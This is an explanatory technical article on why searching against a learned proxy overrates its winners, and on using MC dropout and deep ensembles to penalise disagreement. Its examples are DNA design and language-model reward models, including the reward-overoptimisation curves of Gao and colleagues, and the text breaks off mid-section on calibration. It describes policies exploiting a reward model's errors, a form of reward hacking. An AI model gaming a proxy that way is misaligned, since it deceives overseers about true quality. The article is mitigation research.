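# Using disagreement from MC dropout and deep ensembles to limit search against a learned objective

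## Why searching against a learned objective goes wrong

Many problems in science and engineering require finding the input that scores highest on some quantity, when each measurement is slow or expensive. A common approach is to train a model on existing measurements and then search for inputs that it scores highly. The trained model is the proxy, and the quantity it predicts is the true objective, sometimes called the oracle. These searches tend to end on inputs where the proxy is wrong. Some methods address this by collecting predictions from several models, or from one model run several times with random units switched off, and giving the score less weight where the predictions disagree.

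How much such a remedy can do depends on how the search goes wrong in the first place. Take a laboratory that wants a stretch of DNA, 200 letters long, that switches a gene on strongly in liver cells. The laboratory has built and measured 10,000 sequences out of roughly 10¹²⁰ possible ones, and it trains a neural network to predict activity from sequence. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, a review of design problems where no further measurement is possible, set out the usual recipe. Training minimises the average squared gap between predicted and measured values. The designer then starts from some input x and repeatedly moves it a small step in the direction that raises the prediction f̂(x) fastest, which is gradient ascent:

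x ← x + η∇f̂(x), with step size η.

DNA letters are discrete, so the designer may let each position hold a mixture of the four letters during the search. An evolutionary search does not need these mixtures because it mutates sequences, keeps the top scorers and repeats.

The second case is a language model answering questions. People compare pairs of its answers, and developers train a reward model to give each answer a single score, with higher scores for preferred answers. This score is a proxy for the true objective, which is what people would prefer. The simplest search is best-of-n, which draws n answers from the language model and returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. "Search" covers all of these procedures because each looks for inputs that the proxy scores highly.

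### Selection favours overestimates

The proxy's score for a candidate is the candidate's true value plus an error. A candidate can rank first because its true value is high or because its error is large and positive, and picking the highest score selects for both. So a proxy can be right on average over all the candidates and still overrate the one it ranks first. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where analysts rank options by estimated value. Statisticians also call it the winner's curse.

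The cleanest case has n candidates of exactly equal true value, with independent errors that follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation e. The winner is then simply the candidate with the largest error. All n errors fall below z·e with probability Φ(z)ⁿ, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ its density, so the winner's expected error is e·κₙ, with

κₙ = ∫ z · n φ(z) Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz.

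This comes to about 1.54 at n = 10, 2.51 at n = 100 and 3.24 at n = 1,000. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula κₙ ≈ (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴, which matches those values to within 0.01. If the laboratory ranks 1,000 equally good sequences with a proxy whose typical error is one unit, it should expect the top sequence to score about 3.24 units above the average despite being no better than the others.

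Real candidates differ in true value, so part of the winner's advantage is real. Suppose the true values are also normal, with standard deviation s. The winner's expected advantage on the proxy is κₙ√(s² + e²), and a fraction s²/(s² + e²) of it is real. With s = e = 1 and n = 100, the winner's expected proxy score is 3.55 units above average and its expected true value is 1.77 units above average, so the search still helps, but only half as much as the proxy indicates.

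The expected overestimate is also smaller when errors are correlated. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the shared part shifts all candidates' scores equally and doesn't affect their ranking, so the expected overestimate is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors. A thousand near-copies of one DNA sequence, whose errors tend to be correlated, therefore produce a smaller expected overestimate than a thousand unrelated sequences.

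Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of test items. With 16 selection items, reused from round to round, the final score overstated accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The models were scored by an average over too few items, with no learned proxy, so these figures show how much selection on noise alone can inflate a score.

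### Inputs unlike the training data

The typical size of a learned proxy's error varies between candidates, whereas the calculation above treats it as constant. Training keeps the average error low on the measured examples but does little to constrain predictions for out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those examples. An extensive search moves towards such inputs because the measured examples are few and the highest predictions usually lie elsewhere.

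Suppose that, in the earlier example, 990 of the 1,000 candidates resemble the training data and have errors with standard deviation 1, while the other ten are unusual and have errors with standard deviation 3. If all the true values are equal, the largest error averages about 3.2 among the 990 and about 4.6 among the ten, so the winner usually comes from the unusual one per cent. Even if each of the ten is truly worse by one unit, one of them still wins more often than not. The search then does harm, which it could not do when all the errors had the same spread.

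Errors outside the training data are also systematic. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and a search will then lengthen answers well past the point where this helps. Similarly, suppose that measured DNA sequences with two copies of some binding site (a short pattern to which a regulatory protein attaches) are more active than sequences with one. A network that extends the trend will give a very high score to a sequence with twelve copies, even though nobody has measured such a sequence.

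Good test accuracy is weak protection, because the test examples usually come from the same distribution as the training examples. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, with data built so that no assignment rule could beat a random one. A predictive model nevertheless predicted employment gains of around 60% from the optimised assignments. They also prove that the false gain can be arbitrarily large even when the model is accurate on held-out data, stable when refitted on resampled data, and well calibrated. One cause is regularisation, which pulls estimates towards a default value to prevent overfitting. This pull dominates where data are scarce, so a truly poor option that few people have tried can look close to average. Of 55 papers in *Management Science* that report gains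 from data-driven decisions, all but two used a model's predictions to estimate the gain.

### The overoptimisation curve

As a search optimises a proxy harder, the true score often rises for a while and then falls, while the proxy score keeps climbing. The stage after the true score peaks is called overoptimisation. Several groups training language models had noticed it, but Gao and colleagues were the first to measure it systematically. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to stand in for the true objective. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of them. They then searched against each proxy and tracked both scores.

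To plot such a curve one needs a measure of how far the search has gone. Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence, which is the average, over answers from the optimised model, of the log of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its original one. For best-of-n the value follows from n alone. Rank the original model's answers by proxy score, so that each has a quantile u between 0 and 1. A single draw has u spread evenly; the best of n draws has density n uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is therefore

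KL = ∫ n uⁿ⁻¹ log(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n−1)/n,

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The derivation assumes that no two answers tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) contains a proof that the formula is in general an upper bound. A model that always gives the same answer makes the gap plain: its best-of-n divergence is zero for every n.

| n | Expected overestimate of the winner, equal true values (standard deviations) | Best-of-n KL (nats) |
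|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.9 |
| 12,500 | 3.91 | 8.4 |

The last row shows the largest n in the best-of-n experiments from *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023). Generating and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on a high-end graphics processor, which explains why few experiments go much further.

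Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score fitted d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where d = √KL and α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, so the search has lost all its gain once KL reaches four times its value at the peak. They chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held at n = 60,000, about 10 nats, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted after the fact. Larger proxies had smaller β, and their gold scores declined more slowly. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same scores, so a KL value that is safe for one method is weak evidence of what is safe for the other.

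Selection on noise alone does not explain the fall if true values and errors are both normal and the errors have the same spread for every candidate, because the expected true value then keeps rising with the proxy score, as in the s = e = 1 example. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the errors have some other distribution or there is a different mechanism, and they expect the main cause to be the proxy's failure on out-of-distribution answers. They infer this from the shape of the curve and did not measure how the proxy's error changes with distance from the training data. Their explanation does fit the example of the ten unusual candidates, where unequal errors caused the harm.

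### Which uncertainty more data can remove

More data helps a proxy that fails where data are missing, but only up to a point. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score that best-of-n could reach grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For their smallest proxy, growth in log M fits almost equally well (R² of 0.990, against 0.992 for √(log M)), so the exact form is uncertain. The returns are slow under either form. Over that 500-fold increase in data, √(log M) rises by only about 40%.

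Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the true objective at some input, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome itself. Suppose a laboratory measures one DNA sequence sixteen times and the readings scatter with a standard deviation of, say, 1 unit. A seventeenth reading will be just as noisy, and that uncertainty is aleatoric. The uncertainty about the sequence's average activity is epistemic, and the sixteen readings have reduced it to 1/√16, or 0.25 units. Preference data are noisy in the same way. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between human annotators at 60–75%. More data will not make people with different tastes agree, but it will give a better estimate of how many prefer each answer.

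When the goal of a search is a high average outcome, the main concern is epistemic uncertainty. A sequence whose readings scatter widely around a high average is still a good sequence, and a rule that avoided all uncertainty would reject it. Noise still matters indirectly, because noisy labels leave more epistemic uncertainty for a given amount of data. Any additional data also needs to resemble the sequences being scored. Another 10,000 sequences with one or two binding sites would reveal little about a sequence with twelve. Bastani and colleagues point out that if the proxy's form cannot represent the true objective, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve, the bias remains even with unlimited data.

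A search therefore needs an estimate, for each candidate, of how wrong the proxy might be there, and it needs one without querying the true objective. Disagreement between plausible models is a natural thing to try. Suppose five networks all fit the measured sequences about equally well, and on the sequence with twelve binding sites they predict activities of 4, 9, 2, 7 and 5. The data evidently do not fix the answer. For any true value f, with f̄ the average prediction and σ the standard deviation of the predictions (dividing by the number of models),

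average of (prediction − f)² = (f̄ − f)² + σ².

Here σ is about 2.4, so the root-mean-square error of the five networks is at least about 2.4, whatever the true value is. The identity gives no upper limit on this error, because the first term can be large even when σ is small.

Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo (MC) dropout can produce such sets of predictions with little computation, though Kim and colleagues warn that their uncertainty estimates can be unreliable in practice. They also note that a laboratory that can run new experiments may seek out uncertain candidates to learn from them, while one that must commit to a final design has reason to avoid them. The proposal for the second laboratory is to use disagreement to decide how far to trust the proxy, for instance by subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the score. This can work only if disagreement is larger where the proxy's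 error is larger among the candidates the search selects, since those are the most likely to have errors that inflate their scores.

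## Computing disagreement with MC dropout and deep ensembles

MC dropout takes all its predictions from one trained network, whereas a deep ensemble trains several networks. Both finish with the same arithmetic. For each candidate x, collect M predictions f₁(x), …, f_M(x) and compute

f̄(x) = (1/M) Σ f_m(x)

σ(x) = √[ Σ (f_m(x) − f̄(x))² / (M − 1) ].

Dividing by M − 1 instead of M removes the bias in the variance of a small sample. For the five predictions in the binding-site example (4, 9, 2, 7 and 5), this raises σ from 2.4 to 2.7. The change multiplies every candidate's σ by the same factor, so it matters only when comparing sets of predictions with different M or deciding how heavily to penalise disagreement. Predictions differ for largely different reasons in MC dropout and deep ensembles, so σ measures something different in each.

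### MC dropout

Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting. At each training step it sets the output of each unit to zero with probability r, the dropout rate, and most software divides the surviving outputs by 1 − r so that the expected total stays the same. Normally the dropping stops when training ends. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on and using the spread of the resulting predictions as a measure of uncertainty:

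1. Train one network with dropout at rate r and with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights.
2. At prediction time, draw a random mask that switches off each unit in the dropout layers with probability r.
3. Pass x through the masked network and record the prediction.
4. Repeat with new masks until there are T predictions, then compute f̄ and σ as above with M = T.

Their justification is Bayesian. A Bayesian treatment of a neural network would start from a prior distribution over the weights, update it on the data to get a posterior distribution, and average predictions over the posterior. The exact calculation is intractable. Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions, where KL divergence measures closeness. Gal and Ghahramani chose the family that a dropout mask generates: take a fixed weight matrix and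 set random columns of it to zero. If q is such a distribution over the weights ω and p(ω) is the prior, the quantity to minimise is

−∫ q(ω) log p(data | ω) dω + KL(q(ω) ‖ p(ω)).

The first term measures how badly the masked networks fit the data. Dropout training estimates it by drawing one random mask per training example. The second term reduces approximately to weight decay. A network trained with dropout in the usual way has therefore approximately minimised this objective, and each mask drawn at prediction time gives a sample from q. This makes q a good choice within its family, but the family may not contain any distribution close to the true posterior.

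Gal and Ghahramani's full predictive variance is σ² + 1/τ. Here τ = (1 − r)l²/(2Nλ), where N is the number of training examples, λ is the weight decay and l is a prior length-scale. The 1/τ term is the aleatoric part, which a search for a high average outcome should leave out.

MC dropout has two settings, the dropout rate and the number of forward passes. Gal and Ghahramani used dropout rates of 0.1 or 0.2 in networks with 1,024 units per layer, 0.5 before the last layer of an image classifier, and 0.05 or 0.005 in networks of 50 units trained on small datasets. These rates span a hundredfold range, so there is no safe default. They used 1,000 passes for plotting and found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate. The passes can run in parallel.

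The mean of T passes has a standard error of σ/√T, or about 0.32σ at T = 10. If each candidate gets its own masks, this error varies between candidates, and the search favors candidates whose error is high. Among 1,000 equally good candidates with equal σ, the winner's mean would be about one σ too high (3.24 × 0.32) from mask noise alone. Drawing T masks once and applying them to every candidate avoids much of this, because similar candidates then share most of the noise. It also means that gradient ascent optimizes a fixed function.

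The type of unit also affects σ. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on atmospheric carbon dioxide readings from Mauna Loa and had them predict values beyond the end of the record. With rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, σ kept growing with distance from the data. With tanh units, whose outputs level off, σ stayed bounded. A bounded σ does little to limit a search that can move arbitrarily far from the data.

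### The objection that dropout variance need not shrink with data

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as data accumulate, but Ian Osband argued in a 2016 workshop paper that the uncertainty from dropout at a fixed rate does not. To see why, suppose a network's prediction for some input is the sum of contributions from two units, 1.0 and 0.5, and the dropout rate is 0.1. Dropout divides each surviving contribution by 0.9, the probability of keeping a unit, which makes them 1.11 and 0.56.

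| Units kept | Probability | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.81 | 1.67 |
| Larger only | 0.09 | 1.11 |
| Smaller only | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| Neither | 0.01 | 0 |

The mean is 1.5, as it should be, and the standard deviation is about 0.37. In general, for a prediction that is a sum of contributions c_k,

σ² = [r/(1 − r)] Σ c_k².

The number of training examples does not appear in the formula for σ, so σ is 0.37 whether ten examples or ten million produced these contributions. More data could change the contributions, but there is no reason to expect it to drive them to zero. For a target y, the squared error averaged over masks is (Σc_k − y)² + [r/(1 − r)] Σc_k². More data gives a more precise estimate of the average of y but doesn't change the weight on the second term, so the contributions settle at values that keep σ above zero.

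In *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, Verdoja and Kyrki (2020) corrected an error in Osband's calculation of the optimal weights and tested the result. They fitted a single layer of 500 units to 3,200 numbers with a mean of 10. When the numbers had a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of their average was 0.018, and a dropout rate of 0.2 gave σ of about 0.24. When the standard deviation was 10, the standard error rose tenfold to 0.18, but σ rose only to about 0.28. Raising the dropout rate to 0.5 had a much larger effect, taking σ to between 0.46 and 0.50, so σ in this experiment mostly reflected the chosen dropout rate.

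They also found that σ grows in proportion to the prediction, which is a problem for a search that looks for large predictions. If σ were exactly a fixed fraction of f̄, a penalty that subtracts a modest multiple of σ would not change the ranking of candidates with positive scores. The proportionality is strongest when dropout comes just before the final linear layer, so they suggest limiting dropout to inner layers where outputs vary widely. In another test, they trained a deeper network on noisy data with a constant average. When the last layer had a bias term (an added constant), training set all the weights to zero and put the constant in the bias, so σ vanished. Without the bias term, σ was the same everywhere and depended on the dropout rate.

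Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of the objection for any architecture. Duplicating every training example leaves the average loss unchanged, so the best weights and the spread of dropout predictions stay the same too. They call the lemma "somewhat contrived". The lemma also holds the weight decay fixed, whereas Gal and Ghahramani's formula for τ implies that weight decay should halve when the data double. Halving it constrains the weights less, but the dropout masks still drop as many units as before.

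Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, largely accept the premise and reply that the dropout rate should not be fixed. At a fixed rate, a network can reduce its dropout variance only by shrinking its weights, and then it fits the data badly. They argue that the rate should fall toward zero as data accumulate. One way to choose the rate is to train at several and keep the one that gives the highest log-likelihood on held-out data. Searching over rates takes a lot of compute for large models, especially if each layer has its own rate, and must be repeated whenever the dataset grows.

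Their alternative learns the rate together with the weights. To the usual data-fit loss they add, for each layer and up to constant factors,

(1/N) [ ½ l²(1 − r)‖W‖² − K·H(r) ],

where W is the layer's weight matrix before masking, K is its number of units and H(r) = −r log r − (1 − r) log(1 − r) is the entropy of one unit's mask. Entropy is highest at r = 0.5, so this term pulls the rate towards 0.5, and dividing by N weakens the pull as data accumulate. A mask of zeros and ones has no usable gradient with respect to r. During training they therefore replace each on-off choice with a continuous number between 0 and 1, usually close to one end, which varies smoothly with r. The name comes from the Concrete distribution, from which these numbers are drawn.

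In a test on a noisy straight line, the learned dropout rates were near 0.5 in every layer with 10 data points and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. Epistemic uncertainty also fell. This contradicts the claim that dropout uncertainty cannot respond to data, but the rates changed only modestly. By the formula for σ² above, lowering r from 0.5 to 0.3 with the contributions unchanged reduces σ by 35%, whereas a thousandfold increase in data reduces the standard error of an average by a factor of 32. Any further fall in σ has to come from changes in the weights. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that learning the rates improves the approximation but point out that there is no guarantee of how fast it improves.

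A search can rescale σ, so its overall size is easier to correct than its variation across candidates. σ needs to be larger for candidates that the data cover poorly. A learned dropout rate is the same for every input, so any such difference must come from the contributions c_k. In ReLU networks, these often grow away from the data, as in the Mauna Loa plots, but they can also be large where data are plentiful.

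### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed training separate networks instead:

1. Choose the number of networks M. They recommend 5.
2. Give each network its own random starting weights.
3. Train each one on the whole dataset, with the examples in a different random order.
4. Pass x through all M networks and compute f̄ and σ.

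A deep ensemble does not require the network to use dropout, and the M training runs can run in parallel. The members differ because a neural network's loss has many low points, and different starting weights and data orders lead training to different ones. The members fit the training data about equally well but can make different predictions on other inputs.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also let each network output a variance. Instead of a single number, member m outputs a mean μ_m(x) and a noise variance s_m²(x), and training minimises

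½ log s_m²(x) + (y − μ_m(x))² / (2s_m²(x)).

The second term penalises errors more heavily where the network gives a small variance, and the first stops it from giving a large variance everywhere. The ensemble's total variance is

(1/M) Σ s_m²(x) + (1/M) Σ (μ_m(x) − μ̄(x))²,

where μ̄ is the average of the means. The first sum estimates noise in the outcome, and the second is the disagreement that a search needs. The original recipe includes one more optional step, which adds slightly perturbed copies of the training examples, each perturbed in the direction that raises the loss. It helped on some datasets and not on others.

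Five-member ensembles assigned higher probability to held-out outcomes than MC dropout did on eight of ten regression datasets, although their average predictions were less accurate on eight of the ten. This is weak evidence about disagreement because the probability score depends on total variance. The ensembles had learned noise estimates that vary with the input, while the dropout figures, taken from Gal and Ghahramani, used a single noise level per dataset. An image test is more relevant to search. Networks trained on handwritten digits were given letters to classify, which belong to none of the ten classes. The ensemble's predictions became less confident as members were added, while MC dropout still gave some letters a digit label with high confidence.

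### How noisy the estimate is

A standard deviation computed from five numbers is itself only a rough estimate. If the members' predictions are independent draws from a normal distribution, the standard error of σ, as a fraction of its true value, is

√(1 − c²), with c = √(2/(M − 1)) · Γ(M/2) / Γ((M − 1)/2),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The average estimate is c times the true value, so small ensembles also understate σ slightly.

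| Members | Relative standard error of σ | Average understatement | Chance that σ comes out below half its true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46% | 11% | 22% |
| 5 | 34% | 6% | 9% |
| 10 | 23% | 3% | 1.3% |

The error in σ falls roughly as 1/√(2(M − 1)), so a 10% error takes about 51 members. An error of a third might be tolerable for a single prediction, but a search that penalises disagreement compares thousands of candidates and favours those whose σ is underestimated by chance. With three members, more than a fifth of unrelated candidates will get a σ less than half of what it should be. The problem is worst when the search covers many different kinds of candidate, because near-copies of one candidate are scored by the same members and so get similar errors.

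Adding members also improves the mean, but the gains shrink quickly. On ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues report error rates of 22.2% for one network, 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten. An ensemble size chosen for accuracy may therefore be too small for estimating σ.

Extra passes take little compute with MC dropout, so sampling noise is less of an obstacle. Too few passes can still mislead, because dropout predictions need not be normally distributed. In the two-unit example, there is a 12% chance (0.81¹⁰) that all ten passes keep both units, which makes σ exactly zero. A thousand passes would fix this, but they would only measure the spread created by the masks more precisely, and that spread may be the wrong quantity.

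### Where the members' differences come from

Random starting weights alone do not always produce useful disagreement on out-of-distribution inputs. In the DNA example, a linear model might have a single weight that is multiplied by the number of binding sites beyond the second. If no measured sequence has more than two sites, the data never change this weight. Without weight decay, each ensemble member keeps its random starting value. If those values have a standard deviation of 0.1, the ten extra sites in a twelve-site sequence contribute 10 × 0.1 = 1.0 to σ. That contribution reflects the designer's choice of starting weights, not biology. With ordinary weight decay, the weight shrinks to zero in every member, and this part of the disagreement disappears on the unfamiliar sequences where it was needed. Real networks are not linear, but the example shows how members can agree about inputs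 unlike any that were measured.

Bootstrapping is an older way to make ensemble members differ. Each member trains on its own sample of N examples, drawn with replacement from the N available. A sample omits any given example with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37% for large N, so each member sees about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bootstrapping made their ensembles worse, and they recommend it mainly for models that would otherwise all reach the same solution. It doesn't help with the twelve-site sequence, because none of the measured sequences being resampled has more than two sites.

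Osband and colleagues add diversity that does not depend on the data. Each member k gets a second network p_k with fixed random weights, and its prediction is the sum f_k(x) + p_k(x). Training adjusts only f_k, so that the sum fits a resampled or noise-perturbed copy of the data. Near the training examples, f_k learns to cancel p_k. Training does not force it to do so far from them, so the members tend to keep their random differences there. The fixed network is called a randomised prior function because it acts as a Bayesian prior.

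In a linear model with normally distributed noise and prior, the procedure gives exact draws from the Bayesian posterior. The simplest case has one unknown θ with a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1, and n readings y_i of it, each with noise of variance 1. To build a member, draw a random prior value θ̃, add fresh noise of variance 1 to each reading to get ỹ_i, and find the θ that minimises Σ(ỹ_i − θ)² + (θ − θ̃)². The answer is

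θ = (Σ ỹ_i + θ̃) / (n + 1).

The variance of θ across members is (n + 1)/(n + 1)² = 1/(n + 1), which is the exact posterior variance. So σ is 0.5 after 3 readings, 0.25 after 15 and 0.1 after 99. With dropout at a fixed rate, σ does not shrink this way as readings accumulate. If the members shared their readings and had no random θ̃, they would all reach the same θ and σ would be zero, however few readings there were.

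Osband and colleagues tested randomised priors on reinforcement-learning tasks in which an agent must explore for a long time before finding any reward. In one family of tasks, the agent receives a reward only if it makes every one of N moves correctly, with N up to 60. Ensembles of 20 bootstrapped networks solved the large versions only when they had randomised priors. Pulling each member's weights towards its own random starting values, a simpler way to add a prior, gave little or no benefit. In a task of swinging a pole upright, only the version with randomised priors ever earned a positive total reward. These agents seek out disagreement, so the results are good evidence that randomised priors create it in unvisited situations. A search that avoids disagreement also needs the size of the disagreement to match the proxy's error, which the tests did not measure. The designer still has to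 choose the scale of the prior networks, which sets how large σ becomes far from the data.

### Cheaper ensembles for large models

Using five separate networks is practical for predicting the activity of short DNA sequences. For a reward model with billions of parameters, five copies need about five times as much memory and about five times as much compute for training and scoring, and all five must remain available while reinforcement learning trains the language model. Most ensembles that use less compute and memory share a large part of the network between members.

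| Version | What differs between predictions | Training cost | Cost of scoring one candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | Masks | One network | T passes |
| Deep ensemble | Starting weights, data order | M networks | M passes |
| Ensemble with randomised priors | The same, plus a fixed random network each | M networks, with an extra pass through each prior | M passes, plus M through the priors |
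| LoRA ensemble | Small adapters in each layer | One base model and M adapters | M passes |
| Several heads | Final layers only | Little more than one network | One pass, plus M small heads |

If dropout acts only on the input to the final layer, MC dropout needs one pass through the rest of the network and T evaluations of the final layer.

A multi-head ensemble runs each answer once through a shared encoder, which turns the text into a list of numbers, and then applies several small output layers to that list. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) compared three linear heads on one encoder with three separate reward models of 1.3 billion parameters each. The shared version needed one pass over the preference data, while each separate model needed three, and it used less memory during reinforcement learning. Both reached similar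 gold scores. The experiments used the lowest of the three scores instead of σ, so they do not show whether σ across heads would be as informative as σ across separate models.

Sharing also limits which differences can appear. If the encoder maps two different answers to the same list of numbers, every head gives them the same score, and no disagreement between heads can reveal that they differ. Linear heads on a frozen encoder have a further problem. Their training loss has no separate low points, so with ordinary weight decay and the same data all the heads converge to the same weights from any start, and σ goes to zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty in reward models, uses small multi-layer heads and adds to each head's loss the penalty

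(λ/d) ‖θ_k − θ_k,start‖²,

where θ_k contains the head's d weights. The penalty pulls each head towards its own random start instead of towards zero, which preserves some diversity. It is close to the simpler prior that helped Osband and colleagues little on their exploration tasks, though a small head on a fixed encoder is a much smaller network to regularise, so the result may not carry over.

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, lets training adjust more of the network. It freezes each large weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, where B and A are long, thin matrices. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, a rank-8 correction has about 33,000 trainable numbers instead of 4.2 million. An ensemble can store one copy of the frozen model and several sets of corrections. This saves memory, but each member's corrections change the computation in every layer, so each candidate still needs M full passes.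 *RewardUQ* tested heads on models of up to 32 billion parameters, but stopped at 4 billion for LoRA ensembles and for a version with MC dropout because of the compute required. No method it compared was best in every case, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method.

### Centring the scores of reward models

Before σ means anything for a reward model, each member's scores need a common zero point. A proxy for DNA activity learns from measured values, which fix the zero. A reward model learns only from comparisons. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer y to answer y′ for the same prompt is

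1 / (1 + exp(−[R(y) − R(y′)])),

where R is the score. Adding a constant to both scores leaves the difference, the probability and the training loss unchanged. Each ensemble member can therefore end training with its own arbitrary constant.

| | Answer A | Answer B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Member 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Member 3 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| σ | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The three members make identical predictions about which answer people prefer, yet the calculated disagreement is 3 for each answer. The constants mask real disagreement because they raise σ by different amounts for different answers; a uniform increase would leave the ranking unchanged. When the constants are unrelated to the members' other differences, the variances add, so an answer with real disagreement of 0 gets σ = 3 and an answer with real disagreement of 1 gets σ = √10, or about 3.16. The penalty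 then separates the two answers by 0.16 instead of 1. When the constants are correlated with the other differences, even the order can change. Taking the lowest score, as Ahmed and colleagues do, has a similar weakness, because member 3 would give the lowest score for nearly every answer and the ensemble would behave like a single model.

*RewardUQ* describes centring as a crucial step that practitioners often overlook. Its remedy adds another penalty to each member's training loss,

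(γ/n) Σ (R(y⁺) + R(y⁻))²,

where the sum runs over n training pairs, y⁺ is the preferred answer in a pair and y⁻ the other. The penalty is smallest when the two scores are equal and opposite, so it fixes the zero point without changing the difference that the model needs to learn. In the example, every member would move towards scores of 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, and σ would fall to zero.

A designer can also centre the scores after training by subtracting from each member its average score over a set of reference answers. But one constant per member may not be enough. People compare answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a member's scores for one prompt doesn't change the loss, and that constant can differ between prompts. In best-of-n, all the candidates answer one prompt, so the designer can subtract each member's average over those n answers before computing σ. In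 reinforcement learning, where each prompt may have only a few answers at a time, the designer can instead score a fixed reference answer to each prompt and compute σ from the differences R_k(y) − R_k(y_ref). This requires scoring one extra answer per prompt.

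## Testing and rescaling the estimate before relying on it

The calculation of σ doesn't compare it with actual errors. To make that comparison, a designer sets aside some measured examples before training, then computes f̄ and σ for each one and records the error |y − f̄|, where y is the measured value. The ranking of σ is wrong if σ isn't larger where the errors are larger, and its scale is wrong if σ is, say, half the typical size of the errors. Either fault can occur without the other, but ranking matters more to a search because it has to choose between candidates.

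Measurement noise can make a correct σ look too small. Suppose the proxy's typical error is 0.5 units and each reading has noise with a standard deviation of 1. The typical gap between prediction and reading is then √(0.5² + 1²), or about 1.12, which is more than twice the correct σ of 0.5. Averaging sixteen readings per held-out sequence reduces the gap to 0.56. If repeated readings are too expensive, the designer can subtract the noise variance from the mean squared gap.

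### Four checks on held-out data

Spearman's rank correlation is the correlation between the ranks of the σ values and the ranks of the errors. It is 1 if σ puts the errors in the right order, 0 if there is no relation and −1 if the order is reversed. An increasing transformation of σ does not change the ranks, so this check measures ranking separately from scale, as *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) points out.

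A second check of ranking discards the 10% of examples with the largest σ, then the top 20%, and so on, and computes the mean error of the rest, which should fall steadily. Discarding the examples with the largest actual errors first gives the best possible curve of mean error, and the area between the two curves (AUSE) summarises how far σ falls short of that ideal ranking. *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (2024) prefers this area to the rank correlation, which was unstable on small test sets. It also reports that the rank correlation converges to zero as the test set grows. That can't be true in general, because with independent examples the correlation settles at a fixed value that depends on how closely σ and the errors are related. The discarding check is useful for a search because it gives the error a designer would avoid by refusing the most uncertain candidates.

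Interval coverage, the share of measured values that lie within kσ of the prediction, tests the scale of σ. If the errors are normal and σ is right, coverage is 68%, 95% and 99.7% for k = 1, 2 and 3, which are the targets in *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026). Lower coverage means that σ is too small. But coverage is an average, so overestimates and underestimates of σ can cancel. For example, if σ is half the right size for half of the inputs and twice the right size for the others, coverage at one σ is 38% in the first half and 95% in the second. The average is 67%, close to the 68% target. At two σ the average is 84% instead of 95%, so checking several values of k helps reveal the problem.

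Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, reduce this cancelling by comparing only examples with similar σ. They sort the held-out examples by σ and divide them into N bins of equal size. For each bin j they compute the root mean square of σ (RMV) and the root-mean-square error (RMSE). The expected normalised calibration error is

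ENCE = (1/N) Σ |RMV_j − RMSE_j| / RMV_j.

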